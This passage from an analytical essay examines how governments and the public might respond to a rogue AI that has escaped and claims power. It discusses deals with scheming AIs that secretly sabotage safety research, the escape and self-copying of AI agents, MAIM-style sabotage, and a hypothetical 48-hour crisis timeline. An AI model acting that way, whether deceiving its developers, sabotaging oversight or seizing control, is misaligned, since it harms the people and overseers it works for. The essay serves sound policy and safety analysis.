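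Trade would not guarantee peace either, because each side would still attack if it expected the other to. Contracts could also help an AI get rich enough to win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could lose its legal rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. These limits are sensible, but a rogue AI that had already copied itself around the world would have little reason to accept them. Legislatures also change the law slowly, so the proposal is much better suited to preventing a crisis than to ending one.

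### Buying help from weaker AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargaining with misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over. Such an AI might secretly sabotage safety research while expecting its developer to replace it. Its successor might not share its goals, so the AI could gain little by helping the successor win. People can negotiate with the AI now, but its successor does not exist yet.

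The developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report any security holes it knew about. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless.

Even if the rogue AI refused to talk, officials could try to bargain with another AI. A weaker model from the same developer might recognise the signals that the rogue copies used to coordinate, and reveal them as part of a deal. Officials would have to check the information, since the weaker model might prefer the rogue AI to win.

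Redwood Research accepts that a powerful AI would probably ignore such offers or demand a substantial share of control over the future. Weaker AIs might not believe the offers. Redwood's *Being honest with AIs* explains that an AI would struggle to judge an offer because people control so much of what it sees and remembers. A real offer could look exactly like a test. If a negotiation failed, the developer would also remember what the AI had revealed, while the AI might remember nothing.

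*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the simplest version, a prompt that offers money or computing power for doing something verifiable. Such a deal doesn't require the AI to trust a company for decades. But it only works for things officials can check quickly, such as a report of a security hole, which rules out a promise never to seize power.

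Experts disagree about whether any of this is worth considering. A comment on the forum post *Will AI and humanity go to war* compares people facing a superintelligence to ants facing humans, with negotiation only a small part of the ants' survival problem. That is a good objection to relying on deals with a superintelligence, but it does not apply to the weaker systems Redwood Research has in mind.

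### How long would people have anything to offer?

Mohseni uses a mathematical model to ask when an AI that does not care about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. People have two sources of leverage in the model: the AI may need something they supply, and they may be able to damage it. Let θ be the fraction of its maximum output that the AI could produce without people, γ the fraction that people could destroy in a conflict, and *x* the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before. An acceptable deal is possible only if:

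*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of them and *x* is 0.2. If the AI could do 90% of its work without people, and people could destroy 5% of its output, their leverage would be 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is too little for a deal. If they could destroy 15%, their leverage would be 0.25, and a deal might be possible.

Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic because they argue that people can be worth trading with even if an AI is better at everything. An AI might have such valuable work to do that it would rather pay people to do the rest. Mohseni replies that people's work must also be worth more than the resources they need to live well. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the animals could still pull a plough.

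Mohseni's model assumes without proof that AI becomes less dependent on people as it improves. If he is right, governments should make any binding arrangements while they can still halt AI development. They should also be wary of an AI that asks for robot factories or control of chip production, because granting the request would end its need for people.

### When no bargain is possible

If the AI made demands but would not negotiate, officials would have to choose how far to obey. Each choice would leave them with different options later:

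| Response | What it keeps open | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every other response | The AI may use the time better than people do |
| Partial compliance | Essential services, and the chance to refuse later | Each concession may strengthen the AI |
| Open refusal | Legal authority, and clear instructions for officials and the public | The AI may carry out its threat |
| Surrender | Perhaps lives in the short term | People may never regain control |

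Police negotiators usually stall hostage-takers, who become tired and hungry while the police learn more about the building. An AI does not get tired, and it may be spreading. Suppose it takes over 10% more computers each hour while technicians clean 150. If it starts with 1,000 computers, it gains 100 in the first hour and loses 150, so delay helps officials. If it starts with 2,000, it gains 200 and loses 150, so delay helps the AI. The break-even point is 1,500, and officials would have to estimate whether the AI controlled more or fewer computers than that.

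Denmark's experience in the Second World War shows how partial compliance can preserve the option of refusing later. After Germany invaded in April 1940, the Danish government stayed in office and cooperated under protest. In August 1943 it rejected German demands that included the death penalty for sabotage, and it stopped functioning. That autumn, Danes helped more than 7,000 Jews escape to Sweden. But Danish farms and companies had supplied Germany throughout. Germany had also allowed Denmark unusual freedom, and a less patient occupier might not have left a government able to refuse.

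The Netherlands shows the danger of leaving civil servants to decide what to do. When Germany invaded, the government fled to London, but senior civil servants stayed behind with instructions from 1937 to keep working as long as this helped the population more than the enemy. They had to make that judgment one order at a time. Dutch population records and identity cards helped the Germans find Jews, and the Germans and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

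A government facing an AI would need more specific instructions. Officials could ask whether granting one demand would make the next harder to refuse. They might supply electricity to a data centre for another day but refuse to hand over weapons codes, remove manual shutdown switches or provide lists of the AI's opponents. Even a limited concession might achieve nothing. In 2021, the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid criminals about $4.4 million to unlock its computers, but the tool they supplied was so slow that the company also had to use its own backups.

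A government can openly refuse the AI's demands and move out of its reach. In 1940, Norway's King Haakon refused to appoint the Nazi collaborator Vidkun Quisling as prime minister. The legal government continued from London, with control of much of the country's merchant fleet. Refusing preserved the government's authority, but the government also needed a safe place to go and allies who could eventually win the war. A government facing a rogue AI with worldwide reach might have neither.

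Surrendering to an AI would be more dangerous than most historical surrenders, because occupied countries could hope for liberation from outside and their occupiers needed workers. Surrender would make sense only if officials were confident that the AI could carry out its threat, that it would spare people who obeyed, and that resistance would achieve nothing. They would rarely know all three, or even that the message came from an AI.

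### What should officials do about people who help the AI?

Some people would help a rogue AI because it paid them or because they preferred its rule to the government's. Others would not know they were working for it, or would obey because it had threatened their families. A hospital engineer might follow its orders to keep the hospital's power on. Treating all of them as traitors would give them a reason to keep helping, since they would have nothing to gain by coming forward.

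Officials could offer leniency to anyone who quickly reported contact with the AI and stopped helping it. These people might know what it was buying, where its computers were and how it sent instructions. The government should still prosecute those who knowingly gave it weapons, passwords or access to critical machines. Arresting someone who only argued publicly that the AI should rule would punish an opinion without depriving the AI of anything it needed.

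In Mohseni's model, potential helpers also have a selfish reason to refuse. If the AI can get the same service from several groups, they undercut one another until each receives no more than it would have had without a deal. An engineer who expected a privileged place under the AI might therefore be easy to replace. People would have more leverage if everyone able to supply something essential, such as advanced chips, agreed to withhold it.

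American prosecutors might struggle to use the law of treason, because the Constitution limits it to making war on the United States or helping its "enemies", and a court might not count an AI as one. Laws against computer crime would fit many cases better. But neither would settle which orders the hospital engineer should follow. Governments should publish rules for essential workers before or early in a crisis, so that people know what help the law permits. Denmark set many of its rules only after the German occupation, in a 1945 law that punished collaboration retroactively to the first day, although its own government had spent more than three years telling people to cooperate.

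## Would rival governments work together?

No single government could remove every copy of a rogue AI that had spread to many countries. The United States and China would matter most, because their companies build most of the leading models and own many of the computers that could run a copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI endangers every other state. The United States and China would therefore each want the other to find and remove the copies on its own territory.

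Rival governments have cooperated against a common danger before, even while one of them was trying to exploit it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, while the Soviet Union secretly developed smallpox as a weapon.

### Suspicion, opportunism and secrecy

Rival governments might suspect each other of causing the crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Both countries have hackers, and either government would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. An honest denial could also be wrong, because a company in that country might not yet have noticed that one of its agents was missing.

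Governments might also exploit each other's weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual help is worth 10 to each government, and that holding back is worth 4 whatever the other does. A government that helps a rival that holds back gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival will help, helping is the better choice when:

10*p* > 4, so *p* > 40%

Trust would be enough to solve this problem. But if a government could gain 12 by exploiting a rival that was busy helping, it would do better by holding back even if it trusted the rival completely. It might seize disputed territory, for example, or steal AI research from a company in chaos.

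This temptation depends on how dangerous each government thinks the AI is. Leaders would have little reason to seize territory if they expect the AI to destroy both countries, but they would see a rare chance to exploit a distracted rival if they expect engineers to fix the problem within a week. Cooperation might therefore be hardest early in a crisis, when it would help most.

Even governments that wanted to help would hesitate to share evidence. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the same AI systems serve civilian and military purposes, so inspectors checking for forbidden uses could learn about a country's algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Investigators tracing a rogue AI would want much of the same information.

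Rival governments could compare some evidence without revealing much. A cryptographic hash is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as a fingerprint. If American and Chinese investigators found files with the same fingerprint, they would know that the same program had attacked both countries, without either showing the other its copy. But changing a single character changes the fingerprint completely, so this method would fail against an AI that altered each copy of itself.

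### An illustration of the first 48 hours

The following events are invented. They assume that an AI agent has escaped from an American company and that neither government wants a war.

| Hour | What happens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cranes stop at the ports of Shanghai and Los Angeles. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in Virginia, and American investigators trace it to servers in Guangdong. | Suspicion |
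| 6 | The company tells the White House that an agent may have escaped. Advisers want to be certain before telling Beijing, which might take the admission for a cover story. | Suspicion |
| 12 | The President calls Xi Jinping. Beijing asks for the agent's logs and model weights. Washington refuses, because the weights would give China a working copy of an advanced American model. | Secrecy |
| 24 | Washington isolates data centres that its armed forces also use. China sends ships towards Taiwan as a precaution, and the United States sends its own. | Fear of opportunism |
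| 36 | American hackers enter Chinese servers to delete copies of the AI. Chinese defenders can't tell the hackers from the AI. | Suspicion |
| 48 | Technical staff compare fingerprints and find that the same program attacked both ports. | The AI has had two days to spread |

Officials on both sides have a sensible reason for each step. The comparison at hour 48 could have happened on the first day if the technical staff had known whom to call and what to send. The military movements are harder to avoid, because a government that has just lost some of its computers has good reason to worry about an attack. More drastic measures, such as a nuclear explosion meant only to damage electronics, would be even easier to misread.

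### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, they announced another exchange by November and a channel for AI incidents, much like the one participants in Robot Insurgency had wanted. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

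The Chinese and US accounts of the summit described similar arrangements under different names. China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The accounts differed more in tone than in terminology. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. Xi emphasised keeping AI under human control.

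Neither announcement made clear what counted as an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives two experts' views. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, but it could produce so many messages that officials stopped treating them as urgent.

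Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on warnings it hasn't received. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary linked to Chinese state television, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) wanted the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if a government failed to report.

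On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks still aimed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's statement and a more general account from China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

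Trump's position was unclear. On the day of the meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). KJZZ also reported that a meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

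The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was separate from the official dialogue. The two governments scheduled the next round of that dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the September round, and officials were preparing the next within the same trade framework. That framework gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. On his return, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

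### What made the Moscow–Washington hotline useful

The obvious model for the channel is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline was meant to let leaders explain themselves before the other side acted on a mistake. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, so each side had a written text to translate carefully.

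The governments also encrypted their messages with tapes of random characters, which each country delivered through its embassy and used only once. This way, neither had to reveal the methods that protected its other communications. Operators sent test messages every hour so they would quickly notice a broken line.

The hotline proved useful during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet and could see whether they did.

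A hotline for AI emergencies could use the same written messages, constant testing and random tapes. These would also make it hard for an AI to impersonate a president. But Johnson was explaining the movements of aircraft under his command. A president reporting a rogue AI could not promise where it would go next, and Beijing would have little way to check what he told it. The channel would therefore need to connect technical staff who could exchange evidence, as well as leaders.

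A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. China might also decline to talk during an AI emergency if it suspected that the emergency was really an American attack.

### Agreements that wait for a crisis

Even if both sides answered, they would have little time to negotiate. Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" agreements that governments could bring into force when a crisis began. It cites as a precedent an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. A US-led draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

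Chatham House sets three conditions for such an agreement. Governments must settle its scope, main obligations, wording and basic approach to enforcement beforehand. They must divide it into separate parts, so that they can use the ones that fit the crisis. They must also be ready to enforce it through existing bodies, because they will have no time to build new ones. The most contentious questions, such as who pays and how far a country must limit its own sovereignty, can wait until governments decide whether to bring the agreement into force.

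That delay makes drafting easier, since a government can help write the text without promising to use it. But in a crisis, leaders would have to settle the contentious questions within hours. The Kigali Amendment is an imperfect guide because it took effect in 2019, more than two years after its adoption. A rogue AI agreement would be more useful if governments had already approved a small part of it. For example, they could promise to exchange file fingerprints within an hour and to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems.

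The agreement would still be difficult to activate. Chatham House suggests agreeing on "red lines" that trigger the response, but somebody would have to decide whether an AI had crossed one. If either country could activate the agreement alone, it might invent an emergency to get information about its rival. If both had to consent, the country where the AI began could refuse out of embarrassment.

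Chatham House also recommends that countries investigate crises together and announce jointly who was responsible. It considers rapid-response teams most feasible among allies, which already share intelligence. Such teams would help an alliance act quickly, but the Chinese government might not believe a conclusion reached only by the US and its allies.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear of sabotage could restrain governments without a treaty. Their idea, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is based on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a country that raced to build a dominant AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they would feel threatened whether the country lost control of the AI or used it against them.

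The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical because no country can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

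Under this proposal, governments would not rely on threats alone. They would tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. Countries could also build joint off-switches.

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller explains why such attacks would be hard to deter. A government that expects its sabotage to stay secret has little reason to fear retaliation. A country that is losing the AI race might also accept damage to its own projects if it could do more harm to the leader's. If the victim identified the attacker, it might conclude that the attacker was preparing for war. Mueller is also doubtful about deliberately leaving American AI vulnerable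 to reassure China, since private companies own most of it and have many sites.

In the same collection, James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let a country safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures, such as sabotage, to stop a competitor. They might still do so for fear that the competitor will lose control of its AI.

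### Would a habit of sabotage help after an escape?

Preparations for sabotage could help in one respect, because each government would know where the other's largest data centres were and how to disable them. If an AI escaped and its makers were too slow to respond, the other government could act. Inspectors and joint off-switches would be more useful, because both sides would already know how to use them together. These preparations would help less once the AI had spread beyond the sites governments had planned to attack.

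Secret sabotage would make a real AI escape harder to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, and the same unpredictability could hide a rogue AI. Suppose foreign hackers caused 19 serious failures at a country's data centres for every one caused by an escaped AI. An engineer who could not tell them apart would put the chance that an AI caused any given failure at 5%. If hackers caused only one failure for every one caused by an AI, the chance would be 50%. Sabotage could also cause an escape by damaging the software that monitors an agent.

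MAIM would also discourage governments from reporting an escape, because they would be admitting the kind of failure that their rivals had threatened to answer with an attack. A government might instead hide the problem and hope to fix it alone. Rivals could promise to help, and not attack, any country that promptly reported a loss of control, but years of secret sabotage would make that promise hard to believe.

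Mueller recommends improving attribution, partly because it would make secret attacks easier to deter without threatening anyone. If investigators could reliably trace cyberattacks to foreign hackers, they would also be better able to tell when no foreign government was responsible.

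## How would the public behave?

In two of the four Robot Insurgency runs, RAND's participants discussed how ordinary people would react to the attack. In the first turn, before anyone knew who was responsible, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would get in the way of their preferred response. In the second turn, with rogue AI agents spreading around the world, they also considered how people might try to defend themselves. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government would need to track the public's mood and how dangerous people thought the threat was. Nobody played the public, so the exercise is better evidence of how officials and analysts expect people to react than of how people would react.

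Participants never agreed on whether civilians should destroy machines that the AI might control. Some thought the threat was serious enough to justify this as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck machines needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse.

The case against civilians destroying suspect machines is stronger than the case for it, because civilians usually can't tell a hijacked machine from a harmless one. Suppose a city has 10,000 delivery robots, the AI controls 100 of them, and people judge each robot correctly 90% of the time. If they destroyed every robot they judged dangerous, they would destroy 90 hijacked robots and 990 harmless ones. People have judged less accurately than that. In April 2020, Britons who wrongly believed that 5G signals were linked to Covid-19 set fire to dozens of phone masts, including one that served a temporary hospital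 in Birmingham.

Destroying a robot that is attacking someone is easier to justify. But most machines in American homes are not dangerous, and their owners can unplug them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 35% had a smart speaker, 18% had a doorbell with AI features and 13% had a robot vacuum cleaner with AI features.

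### How common is panic?

The word "panic" can describe anything from being frightened to trampling other people. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying disasters in the 1950s, defined it as acute fear and a loss of self-control, followed by flight without regard for others. He found that panic in this sense was rare, and that it was most likely when people thought they might soon be trapped, felt powerless and believed they were on their own.

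Other disaster researchers came to similar conclusions. In *Elite Panic*, Schneier quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit, who says Quarantelli, Kathleen Tierney and other leading sociologists of disaster ended up with great confidence in human nature and a deep distrust of institutions. Solnit is not a neutral source, because she wrote a book praising the communities that form after disasters.

Clarke and Chess (2008) look instead at the people in charge. In *Elites and Panic*, they propose that elites can fear a panic, cause one or panic themselves, with the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States as one example. They describe the argument as evocative rather than definitive. Tierney's account of elite panic, summarised in the Wikipedia article *Elite panic*, includes an obsession with looting, a willingness to use deadly force and a tendency to act on rumours. American troops came close to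 acting on a rumour in 2026, when they prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error.

Fear of panic can also make leaders withhold information from the public, as *Scrap the Myth of Panic* argues in The Scholar's Stage. RAND's participants did not propose this, but a government that shared their fear might be tempted to do it.

People may cope less well with a rogue AI than disaster research suggests. Much of that research concerns floods, fires and earthquakes, which people can see and which usually leave them somewhere safe to go. A rogue AI could be invisible, and the crisis could last for months. If the government shut down telephones and the internet to contain it, people would feel more alone and less able to help themselves, two of the conditions Quarantelli associated with panic.

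People can also do a lot of damage without panicking. When criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran dry. Suppose a city has 100,000 cars that each use 5 litres a day, so its petrol stations normally sell 500,000 litres a day. If every driver tries to buy 25 litres on the same day, they will need 2.5 million litres, five times the usual amount. Each driver is being sensible, because petrol may run out if everyone else does the same. Officials should probably worry more about runs on petrol, cash and food than about stampedes.

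### The "War of the Worlds" broadcast

The most famous supposed panic over a non-human invader began on 30 October 1938, when the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. The play included fake news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers reported terror across the country.

In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that 6 million people had heard the play, that 28% of them took it for news, and that 70% of those were frightened or disturbed:

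6 million × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million people

But the percentages come from a poll taken about six weeks later, after newspapers had reported a panic. In *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), the historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that the audience was much smaller. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% were listening to Welles. Pooley and Socolow also point out that newspapers were losing advertising to radio and so had a reason to make radio look irresponsible. For his book *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners had sent to Welles and the government. He found that some people had been truly frightened, but few had fled.

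Cantril's interviews are still useful, although he deliberately chose mostly people who had been upset. Some listeners tried to check the story and misread what they found. One saw a street full of cars and concluded that people were escaping, while another saw no cars and concluded that the roads had been destroyed. Some thought the invaders were Germans, who seemed more believable than Martians. People who heard that an AI had taken over might similarly decide that China was behind it.

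An AI attack would differ from the War of the Worlds broadcast in two important ways. Nothing had happened in New Jersey, so listeners who turned to another station could learn that the invasion was fictional. In an AI attack, some of the damage would be visible, and a rogue AI might be able to put the same false story on several channels.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

A better documented case is the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. At 8:07 a.m., phones and broadcasters across the state warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter immediately and said it was not a drill. The employee who sent the alert had misunderstood an exercise and believed the attack was real, according to Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*. The software did not require a second person to approve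 the alert.

Officials were slow to correct the mistake. OC Weekly reports that Governor David Ige knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but took about 15 minutes to say so because he couldn't remember his Twitter password. The state's emergency agency posted its first correction on social media after 13 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. It didn't send a correction through the alert system until 38 minutes had passed.

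In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Murthy and colleagues analysed 14,530 original tweets about the alert. During the 38 minutes, people tried to make sense of the warning, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. In the next 38 minutes, they also blamed the authorities, said they had not known what to do and asked how they could trust another alert. The tweets record what people chose to post, so they are a poor guide to how many took shelter.

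When Hawaii sent out a false missile alert in 2018, most respondents to a survey by Sarah DeYoung and her colleagues did not seek shelter at once but looked for more information, according to University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They checked news outlets and social media and watched what other people were doing. Disaster researchers call this "milling". The respondents were volunteers recruited online, so they may have been unusually inclined to look things up. But Jennifer Trivedi, a disaster researcher who began interviewing people in Hawaii two days after the alert, also heard mostly about confusion. Almost nobody she spoke to used the word "panic", according to UDaily's *False-alarm lessons*.

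Officials and reporters did use the word "panic". A Federal Communications Commission official told Congress that the alert had caused "widespread panic" (Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*). MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) described a "doomsday panic" in which families huddled in bathtubs and students ran across a university campus. By Quarantelli's definition, most of this was not panic. The alert had told people to take shelter immediately, and a bathtub may have been the best shelter available to a family.

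Many people did not know what to do. Trivedi's interviewees were unsure whether there were public shelters or whether they should collect their children from school. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) explains that people often delay protecting themselves while they travel home from work, fetch children or wait for relatives. If a government had shut down the phone network to stop an AI, parents would have even more reason to drive to the school.

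People already know what missiles do, and a missile warning has an obvious deadline, after which everybody knows whether it was true. An AI's claim to be in charge would be less familiar, and a dispute over whether it really held power could go on for weeks. The false missile alert in Hawaii provides no evidence about how people behave in a crisis that long.

### Meeting a non-human intelligence

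No one has studied how people react when a non-human intelligence actually claims to rule them. The closest research is on how they would react to the discovery of life beyond Earth. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018) asked 501 people online to imagine that scientists had found alien microbes. Participants described how they and the rest of humanity would respond, and software counted the positive and negative words. The answers were mostly positive, but participants expected the rest of humanity to respond less positively than they would.

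The theologian Ted Peters found a similar gap in a 2008 survey of more than 1,300 people about intelligent aliens. Few religious people expected the discovery of aliens to shake their own faith, but more expected it to cause a crisis for other religions. Officials who expect the public to panic may also be overestimating how strongly other people would react.

Kwon and colleagues also gave 256 other people a real newspaper article, either about possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite or about synthetic life made in a laboratory. People responded more positively to the Martian microbes, which is a bad sign for the reception of an AI, since it is also man-made. But neither kind of microbe could threaten anyone or give orders, so the result is a very weak guide to how people would treat an AI that demanded obedience.

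### Opinion before and after the breakouts

Americans were worried about AI before the breakouts of July 2026, and the polls do not show that they were much more worried afterwards. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021. When Pew asked again in late June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the figure was 52%, according to the survey firm SSRS. The two-point rise from 2025 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

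Two 2026 polls don't show a rise in concern about the pace of AI after the breakouts. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, after the breakouts, 64% of AP-NORC's respondents said it was developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Without the unsure respondents, the figures are 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC. This doesn't show that concern fell, because some unsure respondents might have chosen "about right" if pushed.

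Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, is a better comparison because it repeated a question from March. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the earlier poll. The breakouts had made headlines but had not hurt many people. An attack that killed people or emptied their bank accounts could change opinion much more.

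In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many Americans might therefore reasonably suspect at first that a person was behind an AI's claim to be in charge.

Anyone trying to reassure the public would start with little trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. But people who doubt that the government can regulate AI may still believe local officials who warn them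 not to drink the water.

Many people want to slow AI development, but fewer want to stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September poll, also reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, although most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. AI executives privately expect a public revolt after a disaster, which would begin with more people wanting to slow AI than to stop it.

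Respondents to these polls answered questions about developing future models, not about switching off services that people already use. Half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them every day. If a government had to cut off AI services or a city's electricity, it could not assume that everyone who supports slowing AI development would accept the cutoff.

### Would people accept an AI as their ruler?

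Some people say they would like an AI to replace politicians, but their answers depend heavily on what the question asks. IE University in Spain put two versions of the idea to Europeans:

| Year | Sample | Question, in summary | Europeans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 2,500 adults in eight European countries | Should an AI make important decisions about running your country? | 25% |
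| 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the United States | Should your country have fewer members of parliament and give their seats to an AI with access to your data? | 51% |

The second proposal leaves some human politicians in place, which may be one reason it was more popular. It also gives people a way to vote against politicians. The results varied greatly by country, with 66% in favour in Spain and 69% against in Britain. If the 2021 sample was divided equally among countries, each had only about 250 respondents, and the margin of error was about six percentage points. The difference between Spain and Britain is far too large to be due to chance, but a narrow majority in one country could be.

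Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also describe an AI that a country chooses to put in office and could presumably remove. Even people who dislike their parliament could reasonably object to an AI that took power without permission. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

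Popular support for a rogue AI would probably be small at first. It could grow if the AI kept the electricity running while the government's emergency measures cut it off. People might then follow its instructions for practical reasons, whatever they thought of its right to rule.

### Who could people believe?

If an AI could fake any voice or video, a familiar face on television would no longer prove that a message was real. On 16 March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a television channel's website in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, and Zelensky soon posted a video denying it. The fake was unconvincing, and few people seem to have believed it. A rogue AI could make a much more convincing video and could also fake the denial.

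Official alert systems are harder to imitate than a video, but they have weaknesses. In Hawaii, officials can reach people through phones, television, radio and outdoor sirens (City and County of Honolulu, 2026). The sirens are mainly a signal to look for instructions elsewhere. In 2013, hackers used a Montana television station's emergency equipment to announce that the dead were rising from their graves. Only a handful of viewers called the police to ask about it, perhaps because the claim was so hard to believe. A false announcement of an AI takeover would have sounded less absurd by late 2026.

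Phone alerts can also be faked. In *This is Your President Speaking* (2019), Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker could send fake presidential alerts from portable transmitters, because phones did not check who had sent them. Four one-watt transmitters could reach almost everyone in a 50,000-seat stadium.

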